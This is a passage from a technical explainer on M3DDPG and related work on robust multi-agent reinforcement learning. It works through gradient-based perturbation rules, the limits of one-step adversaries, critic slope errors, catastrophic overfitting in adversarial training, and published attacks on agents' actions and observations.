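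The M3DDPG paper reports that the raw-gradient rule could make learning very unstable, because the scale of the gradients changes during training while $\alpha$ stays fixed. The size of the perturbations also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policies unchanged but makes the critic's gradients, and therefore the perturbations, ten times larger.

The fixed-length rule removes this dependence. It is the only one of the three rules under which $\alpha_j$ is an ordinary perturbation radius, the same in every state. Li and colleagues report that it generally works well but that training was still unstable in some hard environments. They suspect that the size of the actions causes this. Pixel values in images stay on a similar scale, but an agent's action can go from large to tiny within one episode, and a short fixed step can then overwhelm it.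 If a co-agent applies a force of 0.02, a step of 0.1 can reverse the force and quadruple its strength.

The proportional rule addresses this by making $\alpha_j$ a fraction of the action. With $\alpha_j = 0.1$, the force of 0.02 changes by 0.002 and a force of 1 changes by 0.1. However, a co-agent standing still with an action of zero gets no perturbation, even if a sudden movement from rest would hurt the learner. The rule also depends on where zero lies on the action scale. A half-pressed brake has the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 but 0 on a scale from $-1$ to 1, so the rule perturbs it on the first scale but not on the second.

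Li and colleagues justify the proportional rule by citing instability in hard environments, but they present this explanation as a suspicion and give no figures comparing the three rules. They also don't report which rule they used in each experiment.

None of the rules keeps the perturbed action within the permitted range. If a co-agent's force is already at its minimum of $-1$, the step may move it to $-1.1$, and the critic then estimates the value of an action that no agent can take. An implementation could clip the result to the permitted range, much as PGD projects its perturbations back into the allowed region, but the published algorithm doesn't.

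### Where the fixed-length rule comes from

Li and colleagues attribute the fixed-length rule to Goodfellow and colleagues, whose fast gradient sign step is actually different. For a gradient of $(0.3, 0.4)$ and a size of 0.1, the two formulas give

$$0.1 \times \frac{(0.3,\,0.4)}{0.5} = (0.06,\,0.08) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times \mathrm{sign}(0.3,\,0.4) = (0.1,\,0.1).$$

M3DDPG subtracts its step, because it lowers a value, whereas the image attack adds its step to raise a loss.

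Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) give both formulas in *Virtual Adversarial Training* and state that Goodfellow and colleagues originally used the sign. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) had already used the fixed-length formula in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, where they combined Goodfellow's earlier linear approximation with a Euclidean limit to perturb the vectors that represent words. Li and colleagues are therefore right to credit Goodfellow and colleagues with the linear approximation, but not with the shape of the step. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adding a scaled gradient instead of the sign, but found that it improved the network's generalisation much less.

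The sign step and the fixed-length step are the same when a co-agent's action is a single number. With two components, the sign step in the example is about 41% longer and lowers a linear critic's value by 0.07 instead of 0.05. It also moves every component by the full amount, even one that hardly affects the learner. The fixed-length rule seems more natural when the components are directions of movement across a plane, since its limit doesn't depend on the orientation of the axes. A separate limit for each component may make more sense when they are separate controls, such as steering and braking.

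### One update, worked through

Take a learner that wants to match a co-agent's action, and suppose its critic has learned

$$Q = -(a_1 - a_2)^2 .$$

The learner's policy currently chooses $a_1 = 0.5$, and the co-agent's nominal action is $a_2 = 0.3$. The value is $-(0.2)^2 = -0.04$. To find the harmful direction, differentiate with respect to the co-agent's action:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_2} = 2(a_1 - a_2) = 0.4 .$$

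The slope is positive, so lowering $a_2$ lowers the value. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the raw-gradient rule moves $a_2$ by $-0.1 \times 0.4 = -0.04$, the fixed-length rule by $-0.1$, and the proportional rule by $-0.1 \times 0.3 = -0.03$. The learner evaluates its own gradient, $-2(a_1 - a_2)$, at the moved $a_2$.

| Rule | $a_2$ after the step | $Q$ | Gradient for $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation (MADDPG) | 0.30 | $-0.0400$ | $-0.40$ |
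| Raw gradient | 0.26 | $-0.0576$ | $-0.48$ |
| Fixed length | 0.20 | $-0.0900$ | $-0.60$ |
| Proportional | 0.27 | $-0.0529$ | $-0.46$ |

The ranking of the rules depends on the numbers. The raw-gradient rule would make the longest step if the slope were above 1.

In the actor update, the perturbation makes the learner move towards the co-agent faster. If the update shifts the action by a tenth of its gradient, $a_1$ goes from 0.5 to 0.46 under MADDPG and to 0.44 under the fixed-length rule. In the critic target, the perturbation lowers the value that the critic learns. With the same actions as the next actions, an immediate reward of 0 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the target $y$ is $-0.038$ for MADDPG and $-0.0855$ for M3DDPG with the fixed-length rule.

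The perturbation changes the learner's gradient only because the effect of the learner's action depends on the co-agent's action. For this critic, lowering $a_2$ by 0.1 changes the slope for $a_1$ by $-0.2$. If the critic were a sum of two separate terms, one for each agent's action, the perturbation would lower the value but leave the learner's gradient unchanged. That is reasonable, since no choice of $a_1$ would then reduce the harm. The lower value would still enter the critic's targets, so the learner could learn to avoid such situations earlier in the episode.

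Here the learner's best action is 0.3 with or without the perturbation, but in other games the perturbation shifts it. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the effort that the learner and its partner put into a joint task, with $Q = 2a_1a_2 - a_1^2$, so that the learner's effort raises $Q$ only if its partner also works. When the partner contributes 0.3, the learner does best by contributing 0.3 as well. The fixed-length rule lowers the partner's effort to 0.2, and the learner's gradient is then zero at $a_1 = 0.2$, so M3DDPG trains the learner to contribute less in case its partner does.

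In the matching game, the fixed-length rule can also make training less smooth. Suppose the learner has almost matched the co-agent, with $a_1 = 0.31$. MADDPG's gradient is only $-0.02$, so the learner makes small final adjustments. The fixed-length rule still moves $a_2$ by the full 0.1, down to 0.2, and the gradient becomes $-0.22$. If the update overshoots to $a_1 = 0.29$, the harmful direction flips, $a_2$ moves up to 0.4, and the gradient jumps to $+0.22$. The raw-gradient rule gives only $-0.024$ and $+0.024$ at the same two points because its perturbations shrink with the slope. The fixed-length rule takes a full step even where the slope is so small that its direction may be mostly estimation error.

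M3DDPG treats the moved action as a constant when it differentiates with respect to $a_1$, although the size of the raw-gradient step depends on $a_1$. Including that dependence would change the gradient in the table from $-0.48$ to $-0.576$. It would not change the gradients for the other two rules, which move $a_2$ by the same amount whenever $a_1 > a_2$. With several action components, however, the direction of a fixed-length step can also depend on the learner's action.

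Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the same issue with images. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined, so training on sign steps doesn't account for how the adversary will react. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow deliberately blocked gradients from passing through the perturbation by computing it with a frozen copy of the classifier's weights.

### What the step size controls, and what the step costs

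At $\alpha = 0$ the perturbations vanish and M3DDPG becomes MADDPG. As $\alpha$ grows, the learner trains against larger deviations, but the linear approximation gets worse. Li and colleagues write that the policy can be far from the best one for the minimax objective if $\alpha$ is too small, while approximation errors may keep the agents from learning good policies at all if it is too large.

In the matching game under the fixed-length rule, the linear approximation gives a value of $-0.04 - 0.4\alpha$ after the step, while the critic's actual value is $-(0.2 + \alpha)^2$, so the error grows as $\alpha^2$.

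| $\alpha$ | Predicted value | Actual value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $-0.0440$ | $-0.0441$ | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | $-0.08$ | $-0.09$ | 0.01 |
| 1 | $-0.44$ | $-1.44$ | 1 |

A step ten times as long makes the linear approximation's error a hundred times as large. This error doesn't enter the critic target directly, because the target uses the actual value at the moved actions, not the linear prediction. But the step's direction comes from the approximation, so the less accurate the approximation is, the less reason there is to expect that direction to be the most harmful.

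Li and colleagues chose step sizes after trying 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For an action between $-1$ and 1, a fixed-length step of 0.1 covers 5% of the range, and one of 0.001 covers 0.05%. Agents trained with these small steps scored higher than MADDPG agents in the paper's tests. Using a separate $\alpha_j$ for each co-agent also allows different perturbation sizes for teammates and opponents, and Li and colleagues gave teammates smaller ones.

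"Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient" describes MAAL as adding one gradient computation. This applies to each of a learner's two updates, because finding the harmful direction takes one backward pass through the target critic and another through the trained critic. The number of passes per learner doesn't grow with the number of co-agents, because a single pass covers all of their actions, although the critic gets larger. With four agents, each round of training needs eight extra gradient computations, whereas an inner loop of ten steps would need eighty.

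### Later versions

Some algorithms that later papers call M3DDPG don't follow these equations. The version in *SAJA* uses the raw-gradient rule, even though Li and colleagues had found it unstable. Its step size is 0.001, so a critic gradient of length 10 moves an action by only 0.01. This version also has a single critic shared by all agents and trains once per episode instead of after every time step.

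*SAJA*'s critic target perturbs the learner's own next action as well as the other agents'. In the matching game, with a step size of 0.1 for comparison, this moves $a_1$ up to 0.54 and $a_2$ down to 0.26, and the value falls to $-0.0784$, compared with $-0.0576$ when only $a_2$ is perturbed. The critic therefore learns a policy's value when the learner's own actions are perturbed too, which is a different kind of robustness from M3DDPG's. The agents in *SAJA*'s tests at least share a team reward, so their interests don't conflict.

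In the actor update, the *SAJA* version restores the learner's action only after computing the perturbation from the recorded joint action. Li and colleagues' formula doesn't make clear whether that gradient should use the learner's recorded or current action, and the choice can matter. Suppose the buffer recorded $a_1 = 0.1$ and $a_2 = 0.3$, and the learner's policy has since moved to 0.5. At the recorded actions the slope for $a_2$ is $-0.4$, so the raw-gradient rule with $\alpha = 0.1$ moves $a_2$ up to 0.34. That would have hurt the old policy, but it helps the new one by bringing the co-agent closer, which raises the value from $-0.04$ to $-0.0256$. Computing the gradient at the learner's current action avoids this problem.

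*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces ERNIE, a method for cooperative teams that mainly trains policies to respond similarly to slightly different observations. Like M3DDPG, an extension of ERNIE perturbs some agents' actions, but it penalises the resulting change in the team's Q-function. M3DDPG ranks actions only by their value after perturbation, while this penalty depends on how much the value changes. Suppose perturbation lowers one action's value from 10 to 7 and leaves another's at 5. M3DDPG ranks the first action higher because it still yields 7, but a strong enough penalty on the change would favour the second.

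Bukharin and colleagues also found that adversarial regularisation could make training unstable. They argue that when the policy and the perturbation compete on equal terms, a small change in the perturbation can force a large change in the policy. They therefore treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, knowing how the other will respond. The policy is the first player, so its gradient includes the perturbation's response. In the matching game, including this response gives a gradient of $-0.576$, whereas M3DDPG's update gives $-0.48$.

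## Why can one gradient step miss the worst case?

M3DDPG trains the learner against the co-agent actions that one gradient step finds, without checking whether worse ones exist. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their agents explore only the local worst case during training and can still behave badly against opponents with drastically different strategies. The step can miss the worst case even with a perfect critic, because it relies on the slope at a single point, and real critics add further errors.

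### A search can only overestimate the minimum

Let $\mathcal B$ be the set of actions that the adversary may choose for the co-agents, and let $\hat a_{-i}$ be the member of that set that a search returns. No member can have a value below the set's minimum, so

$$\min_{a_{-i} \in \mathcal B} Q_i(\mathbf x, a_i, a_{-i}) \;\le\; Q_i(\mathbf x, a_i, \hat a_{-i}).$$

M3DDPG maximises the right-hand side. As Sun and colleagues point out, raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity below it. Suppose the learner can choose between two actions:

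| Learner's action | Value after one step | True minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |

M3DDPG ranks A above B and estimates A's worst-case value at 5, although the co-agents can reduce it to 1. B is the better choice under the minimax objective. Sun and colleagues use convex relaxation to compute a lower bound on the worst-case value, because a lower bound can't overestimate it.

The overstatement also builds up through the critic's targets. If the search always stops 0.1 above the minimum, the critic's overstatement $D$ settles where $D = \gamma(D + 0.1)$, which gives 1.9 for $\gamma = 0.95$. Minimising over a noisy critic makes its estimates too pessimistic, which may partly cancel this error, but there's no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

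The inequality holds only if the search stays inside $\mathcal B$, and M3DDPG's unclipped steps can leave it. Both sides of the inequality are also values from the same critic, so it doesn't show how either relates to the rewards an agent would actually collect.

### How far the slope can be trusted

Let $\delta$ be a change in the co-agents' actions, $g$ the critic's gradient at the nominal actions and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives at some point along the way. Then

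$$Q(a+\delta) = Q(a) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta .$$

The one-step approximation drops the last term. If the curvature is at most $L$ in every direction, and the change has length at most $r$, the error satisfies

$$\big|\,Q(a+\delta) - Q(a) - g^\top\delta\,\big| \;\le\; \tfrac12 L r^2 .$$

In the matching game, where $Q = -(a_1 - a_2)^2$, the second derivative with respect to $a_2$ is $-2$, so $L = 2$. The bound is then $r^2$, which equals the error in the earlier table of step sizes. As the radius shrinks, this bound falls faster than the slope's effect, which is proportional to the radius, so a short enough step works well wherever the slope isn't zero.

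The same bound limits how much the value after a fixed-length step can exceed the worst case within the same radius. A step of length $r$ against the gradient reaches a value of at most $Q(a) - r\lVert g\rVert + \tfrac12 L r^2$, and no point within that radius has a value below $Q(a) - r\lVert g\rVert - \tfrac12 L r^2$, so the gap is at most $L r^2$. Once $r$ exceeds $2\lVert g\rVert / L$, the curvature can outweigh the slope, and the step may raise the learner's value.

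Many critics, including those in *SAJA*, use rectified linear units (ReLU), which make the surface a set of flat pieces joined at creases. The second derivative is zero on each piece and undefined at the creases, so the bound doesn't apply directly. Under a cruder bound, the error is at most $Gr$ if the gradient never differs from $g$ by more than $G$ in the region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that shorter perturbations also had smaller linearisation errors in ReLU image classifiers.

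"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" introduces gradient alignment, a measure of how consistent the gradient is within the perturbation radius. It is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point within that radius. It equals one if the loss is linear there and is close to zero if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. The M3DDPG paper does not report gradient alignment for its critics.

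### A teammate already at its best action

Take the matching game again, with $a_1 = a_2 = 0.5$. The teammate is doing exactly what the learner wants, and the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_2} = 2(a_1 - a_2) = 0 .$$

The gradient here is zero, so the raw-gradient rule leaves the teammate's action unchanged at any step size. Yet moving the action by 0.1 in either direction lowers the learner's payoff by 0.01, and moving it by 0.5 lowers the payoff by 0.25. The fixed-length rule divides the gradient by its own length, which is also zero, so the step has no defined direction. If an implementation adds a small constant to the denominator, the step is zero again.

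The gradient is rarely exactly zero, but a small gradient is almost as bad for the raw-gradient rule. If the two actions differ by 0.01, the gradient is 0.02, and a step size of 0.1 moves the teammate by 0.002. The value falls to $-0.000144$, while the local worst case for a radius of 0.1 is $-0.0121$. The fixed-length rule finds that worst case. With several action components, though, a step in a badly estimated direction can miss most of the possible harm. If $Q = -u^2 - 9v^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the teammate's deviations from its best action, moving 0.1 from that action lowers $Q$ by 0.01 along $u$ and by 0.09 along $v$.

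This situation should be common in cooperative games. When agents share a reward, each teammate is trained to maximise nearly the same value function that the learner's critic estimates. Successful training therefore pushes the gradient with respect to a teammate's action towards zero wherever the best action lies inside the permitted range. As the team improves, the raw-gradient perturbation shrinks and M3DDPG behaves increasingly like MADDPG. The effect is probably stronger in the critic's targets than in the actor update, because the targets perturb actions from target policies without exploration noise, while the actor update perturbs recorded actions, which scatter around the best one.

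Missing this harm doesn't change the learner's best reply here, but it makes the critic's target too high. The target is 0, although a teammate that strays by 0.5 would reduce the situation's value to $-0.25$. If an earlier choice could lead instead to a situation worth $-0.1$ whatever the teammate did, the learner would still choose the fragile situation over the safer one, because its target is higher.

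### An opponent in the wrong valley

Now let $x$ be an opponent's action, between $-1$ and 1, and suppose that with the learner's own action fixed the critic gives

$$Q(x) = 4x^4 - 4x^2 + 0.4x .$$

This curve has two valleys. They could stand for a pursuer passing an obstacle on one side or the other.

| | $x$ | $Q(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow valley | 0.68 | $-0.72$ |
| Ridge | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Deep valley | $-0.73$ | $-1.29$ |

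Small descent steps from any starting point to the right of the ridge lead to 0.68 and stay there. The learner then prepares for a loss of 0.72, although the opponent can inflict a loss of 1.29 by moving to the other side of the ridge. If the perturbation radius is below about 1.09, the search is correct, because $-0.72$ is the local worst case around 0.68. But it misses the worst case over the full range, which a newly trained opponent might well find.

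The fixed-length rule can also raise the learner's value when the opponent starts near the bottom of the valley. At $x = 0.68$ the slope is about $-0.009$, so the rule moves the opponent to the right by its full length. With a step of 0.1 the opponent lands at 0.78, where $Q = -0.64$. The perturbation was meant to lower the learner's value but raises it by 0.08, which makes the critic's target more optimistic than MADDPG's. The curvature here is about 14, so by the bound $2\lVert g\rVert/L$ any step longer than roughly 0.0013 can overshoot in this way.

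In a zero-sum game, a competent opponent is often near such a minimum, because its training lowers the learner's value. As opponents improve, a fixed-length step away from their actions therefore works less well as an attack. The proportional rule has the same problem, because its step length doesn't depend on the slope either.

Several smaller steps would avoid the overshoot but stay in the same valley. Random starting points would help more, because a start drawn uniformly from the whole range falls left of the ridge about 52% of the time, and descent from there reaches the deep valley. But both remedies need the inner loop that M3DDPG was designed to avoid.

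### When the critic's slope is wrong

These calculations assumed that the critic was correct. In practice it is trained to match values, and a function can match values closely while its slopes are far off. Adding $0.01\sin(100\,a_2)$ to the matching game's critic changes each value by at most 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 1. The true slope in the earlier worked example was 0.4, so this error could reverse the direction of the perturbation.

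D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, study this problem for a single agent with a deterministic policy. Write $Q^\mu$ for the true value function and $\hat Q$ for the critic. They prove that the error in the policy gradient is at most

$$\frac{K}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb E_s \Big\lVert \nabla_a \big(Q^{\mu}(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\big)\big|_{a=\mu(s)} \Big\rVert ,$$

where $K$ limits how strongly the policy's action responds to its parameters. Only the slope of the critic's error appears in this bound, not the size of the error.

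One study measured the slope error by fixing a randomly initialised policy for a simulated pendulum and training only critics. It compared each critic's slope with the true one, computed by differentiating through the simulator. A critic trained in the usual way, to match reward plus discounted future value, failed completely to predict the slope. The study's own method also trains the slope, by differentiating through a model of the environment, and its critic became steadily more accurate. This method took roughly twice as long to train as a similar model-based method.

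D'Oro and Jaśkowski found it surprising that ordinary critics still produce reasonably good policies. One possible reason is that training tends to correct the critic's errors about an agent's own action. If the critic overrates an action, the policy moves towards it, the agent tries it, and the buffer records the worse-than-predicted result. M3DDPG's perturbations get no such correction because no agent carries them out. The usual success of actor-critic training is therefore weak evidence that the critic's slope for co-agents' actions is accurate.

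Well-coordinated agents make the problem worse by producing data with little variety. Suppose the two players of the matching game always chose identical actions. A critic that returned 0 everywhere would fit every recorded reward as well as the correct critic, but it would have no slope for $a_2$. Exploration noise adds variety, but only near the nominal actions. In *SAJA*'s experiments the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a perturbation of 0.1 stays among actions the critic has seen, but one of 0.5 is five standard deviations from the nominal action.

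*SAJA* also gives some indirect evidence that multi-agent critics may be unreliable guides for an attack. Its attack on trained agents perturbs both their observations and their actions, and it normally combines the critic's value with a term that rewards moving far from the usual action. A variant that relied almost entirely on distance did more damage than one that relied almost entirely on the critic in 10 of 15 settings, including all three with M3DDPG agents. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but an attack using a reliable critic should have done more damage than one based on distance, which ignores rewards.

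### SAJA's bound for attacks one time step at a time

*SAJA* includes a theorem that seems to justify this kind of attack. Here "single-step" refers to one time step of the game, not one gradient step. The attacker minimises the critic's value at each moment without planning ahead. The theorem assumes that the critic is nearly correct everywhere:

$$|Q(s, \mathbf a) - V^{\Pi}(s, \mathbf a)| \le \epsilon_Q \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and joint action } \mathbf a ,$$

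where $V^\Pi$ is the team's true value if no attack takes place. It concludes that the value under this attack, $V^h$, is close to the value under the best possible attack, $V^*$:

$$\lVert V^h - V^* \rVert_\infty \le \frac{2\epsilon_Q}{1-\gamma} .$$

The assumption covers even joint actions that never appear in the buffer, and the paper reports no estimate of $\epsilon_Q$.

Even with a perfect critic, the theorem's conclusion doesn't follow. With $\epsilon_Q = 0$, it would mean that an attacker never gains by planning ahead. But suppose a team's return is 0 without interference, and an adversary can push an agent in one of two directions. The first push reduces the team's return by 1 and ends the episode. The second has no immediate effect on the return but leaves the agent beside a ledge, where another push reduces it by 10. The critic's values don't account for further attacks, so they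 are $-1$ for the first push and 0 for the second, and a short-sighted attacker chooses the first. An attacker that plans ahead chooses the second and inflicts a loss of $0.85 \times 10 = 8.5$, using *SAJA*'s discount of 0.85. The gap between the two attackers is 7.5, but the theorem's bound on it is 0.

*SAJA* mentions this kind of trap in its discussion, but its proof removes the relevant term. The critic measures the future without attacks, and the proof needs the future with them. Replacing one with the other adds an error proportional to $\gamma\lVert V^\Pi - V^h\rVert_\infty$, which the proof drops "for simplicity" as a higher-order term. It isn't one, because it is the damage done by the attack itself. For attacks on actions alone, keeping the term gives

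$$\lVert V^h - V^* \rVert_\infty \le \frac{2\epsilon_Q + 2\gamma \lVert V^\Pi - V^h\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.85$, the bound is too loose to be useful, because the best attack could then exceed the short-sighted attack's damage by up to about 11 times the short-sighted attack's largest effect in any state.

Attacks on observations create a further gap, because the proof compares the value at the true state with the critic's estimate at the perturbed state, and these can differ even if the critic is perfect. The proof also assumes an exact minimum over both perturbations, but the algorithm searches for them one after the other, with 20 gradient steps each.

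M3DDPG avoids the trap problem in principle. Its critic is trained to estimate values that already include future attacks, so an adversary that minimises the exact minimax critic one time step at a time is planning ahead. If the critic is instead within $\epsilon$ of the exact minimax values, and the search stops within $d$ of the critic's minimum, the chosen actions are within $2\epsilon + d$ of the worst ones at each time step. The total shortfall over the game is then at most $(2\epsilon + d)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $d = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, this bound is 4, so small errors in the critic and the search can still leave a large gap. The bound again requires a critic that is accurate everywhere.

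### What happened to classifiers trained on one step

An image classifier trained for a long time against a one-step attack can learn to recognise the attack's perturbations and classify perturbed images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues encountered this problem, called label leaking, in early work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The fast gradient sign step uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. They therefore preferred a one-step attack that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability and so doesn't need the correct label.

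The network they trained this way resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training on a one-step attack has two different ideal solutions. In one, no small perturbation does much harm. In the other, the loss surface bends so sharply near each image that the gradient points in a useless direction, so the attack fails even though harmful perturbations still exist. Training can reach this second solution, a form of gradient masking, because the weights it adjusts also determine how good the attack is.

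Tramèr and colleagues' measurements matched the second solution. The average cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The trained network had larger gradients than the ordinary network, so its loss surface wasn't simply flat. Perturbations computed from its own gradient produced an error rate of 26.6%, while perturbations computed on a different, undefended network produced 36.3%. To fix this, they added perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data, because the network in training can't weaken those.

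The failure can also be sudden. Wong and colleagues named it catastrophic overfitting, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced one case on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under a multi-step attack dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment collapsed at the same time. Until then, the multi-step attack's average loss had never exceeded the one-step attack's by more than 5%.

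Wong and colleagues recommended starting each step from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this raised the largest workable radius only from 6/255 to 9/255, and accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. They argued that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the average perturbation, which reduces the linearisation error. To test this, they removed the random start and shortened the ordinary step from 8/255 to 7/255. With training stopped early, the shorter step gave 45.35% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step.

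*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss falls when the attack should have raised it, much as an opponent's step can overshoot the minimum. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, so suppressing them can prevent it. Researchers agree less about the underlying cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the network forgetting features that different classes share, while *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a hidden trigger that the network learns to recognise. *SORA* (2026) lists random starts and adaptive step sizes among the main families of remedies.

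Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 100 batches during the collapse. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average to their collapsed values. The network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so it gave almost no signal that anything was wrong.

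Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images drops by more than 8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without this safeguard and none of four did with it, although Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The protected networks reached 50.45% accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks, almost the same as the 50.49% of the best multi-step method in the comparison. One-step training can thus work well for classifiers, at least at this radius, if robustness is monitored separately from the training loss.

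### Which of these failures affect agents?

In multi-agent training, the clearest evidence concerns the step size. Li and colleagues reported instability, and Sun and colleagues describe M3DDPG's performance as highly sensitive to the step size. Neither observation identifies the cause, which could be linearisation error, an inaccurate critic or changes in the gradient's scale.

Label leaking has no obvious counterpart in M3DDPG. The policy never receives the perturbed actions, and the critic learns from recorded actions, so neither can learn to recognise an attack by its pattern.

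Gradient masking is plausible in M3DDPG but would have to arise less directly than in a classifier. A classifier lowers its training loss by weakening the attack, because the same weights control both. M3DDPG's critic is trained to match its targets, so misleading the adversary doesn't lower its loss, and the policy can't change the critic's weights. However, the policy's update rewards actions against which the one-step attack happens to fail, such as action A in the first table. *SAJA* suggests that adversarial training may even make agents easier to attack by giving their networks more accurate gradients, but it didn't measure that accuracy.

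The perturbations are also much shorter in multi-agent games. A sign step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image changes 3072 numbers and has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Three co-agents that each move by 0.1 change their joint action by only 0.17. The shorter step should reduce the linearisation error, unless the critic's curvature is greater by enough to offset it.

Catastrophic overfitting would be easy to overlook. Li and colleagues tested finished agents against newly trained adversaries, and M3DDPG agents did better than MADDPG agents in all four environments, so a complete collapse in those runs seems unlikely. But a test at the end can't show whether robustness had been higher earlier. Finding out would require comparing the one-step perturbation with a longer search at regular intervals during training, as Pan did. The longer search also needs enough steps, because in Pan's collapsed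 classifiers, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% even as a ten-step attack defeated them.

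## How much more damage do stronger attacks find?

Attacking a frozen, trained policy with both a low-compute method and a more thorough one can show how much damage the low-compute attack misses. If the policy normally earns a return of 100, and the low-compute attack lowers it to 80 while the thorough one lowers it to 30, the low-compute attack has missed at least 50 points of damage. It may have missed more, because an even stronger attack could exist.

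Several studies make such comparisons on continuous-control tasks, but their attacks differ. Some alter the agent's own actions or observations, and others take over another agent. Attacks by co-agents are the most relevant to M3DDPG because it prepares agents for changes in other agents' actions.

### Attacks on an agent's own actions

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compared an attack that treats each time step separately with one that looks ahead. Both attacks use knowledge of a single trained agent's network to alter the agent's chosen action just before the environment carries it out.

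The myopic attack follows the gradient that lowers an estimate of the agent's future reward, and it limits the perturbation at each time step to length $b$. It differs from M3DDPG's step mainly in whose action it perturbs. The look-ahead attack has a total budget $B$ for a window of $H$ time steps. It simulates the window in a copy of the environment, computes a perturbation for each simulated step, and shrinks the perturbations until together they fit the budget. It then applies only the first one, deducts its length from the budget, and replans the remaining steps.

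Lee and colleagues set $b = B/H$ so that both attacks have the same total budget. With $B = 5$ and $H = 5$, the myopic attack can move each action by up to 1, while the look-ahead attack can move one action by 3 and split the remaining 2 among the other four.

The main test was Lunar Lander, in which an agent lands a spacecraft using two continuous controls. The agent was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training stochastic policies. The paper shows the returns from ten episodes per attack as box plots, without exact figures. With $B = 3$ and $H = 5$, only the look-ahead attack lowered the returns. With $B = 5$, the myopic attack also lowered them visibly, but the look-ahead attack lowered them far more. A tester with only the myopic attack would have judged the agent safe at the lower budget.

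The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger on a two-legged walker and on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its advantage in Lunar Lander shrank at large budgets, where both attacks already did about as much damage as possible. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, even the myopic attack lowered returns considerably with a budget of only 2.

Timing explains part of the difference. When the look-ahead attack concentrated its budget in a few strong pushes, the lander often had time to recover before the next one. Smaller pushes at nearly every step put it on a path it couldn't recover from. In one episode, the attack made the lander lift off again after touching down and burn fuel hovering until time ran out.

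These results probably overstate what planning alone would add to M3DDPG's adversary. M3DDPG limits each action separately, so its adversary can't perturb less at some steps in order to perturb more at a critical one. These tests also used large perturbations. Lunar Lander's controls run from $-1$ to 1, and the smallest myopic limit was 0.3, three times the largest step size that the M3DDPG paper tried.

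In another respect, the results may understate the gap. According to the published pseudocode, the look-ahead attack simulates the window with the agent's unperturbed actions, and each perturbation still follows the slope at its own time step. The attack therefore plans the size and timing of its perturbations, but not how one perturbation could make the next one more effective.

The Lunar Lander results also provide little evidence about critics, because the attack on PPO agents uses the probability that the policy gives to an action as its estimate of future reward, assuming that likely actions are good ones. Lee and colleagues also attacked agents with a learned Q-function, which is closer to M3DDPG's situation. The look-ahead attack again did more damage, and both attacks hurt these agents more than they hurt the PPO agents.

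### Attacks on a team's observations

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, attacked cooperative teams trained with MADDPG. In most of their tasks, the team controls one MuJoCo robot. For example, four agents each move one leg of the Ant robot. The attacker can change each number in a chosen agent's observation by at most $\varepsilon$.

Their attack uses a network $f$ that has learned to predict the next state from the current state $s_t$ and the joint action $a_t$. It looks for the change in observations, $\Delta s$, that brings the predicted state as close as possible to a known bad state $s_{\text{fail}}$:

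$$\min_{\Delta s}\; d\big(f(s_t, a_t),\, s_{\text{fail}}\big), \qquad a_t^i = \pi^i(s_t^i + \Delta s^i), \qquad \lVert \Delta s^i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $d$ measures distance and $\pi^i$ is agent $i$'s fixed policy. The attack solves this problem with several steps of projected gradient descent. An expert can choose the bad state, such as one with no forward speed, or it can come from the recorded transition with the lowest reward. On the MuJoCo robots, the recorded state worked at least as well as the expert's choice.

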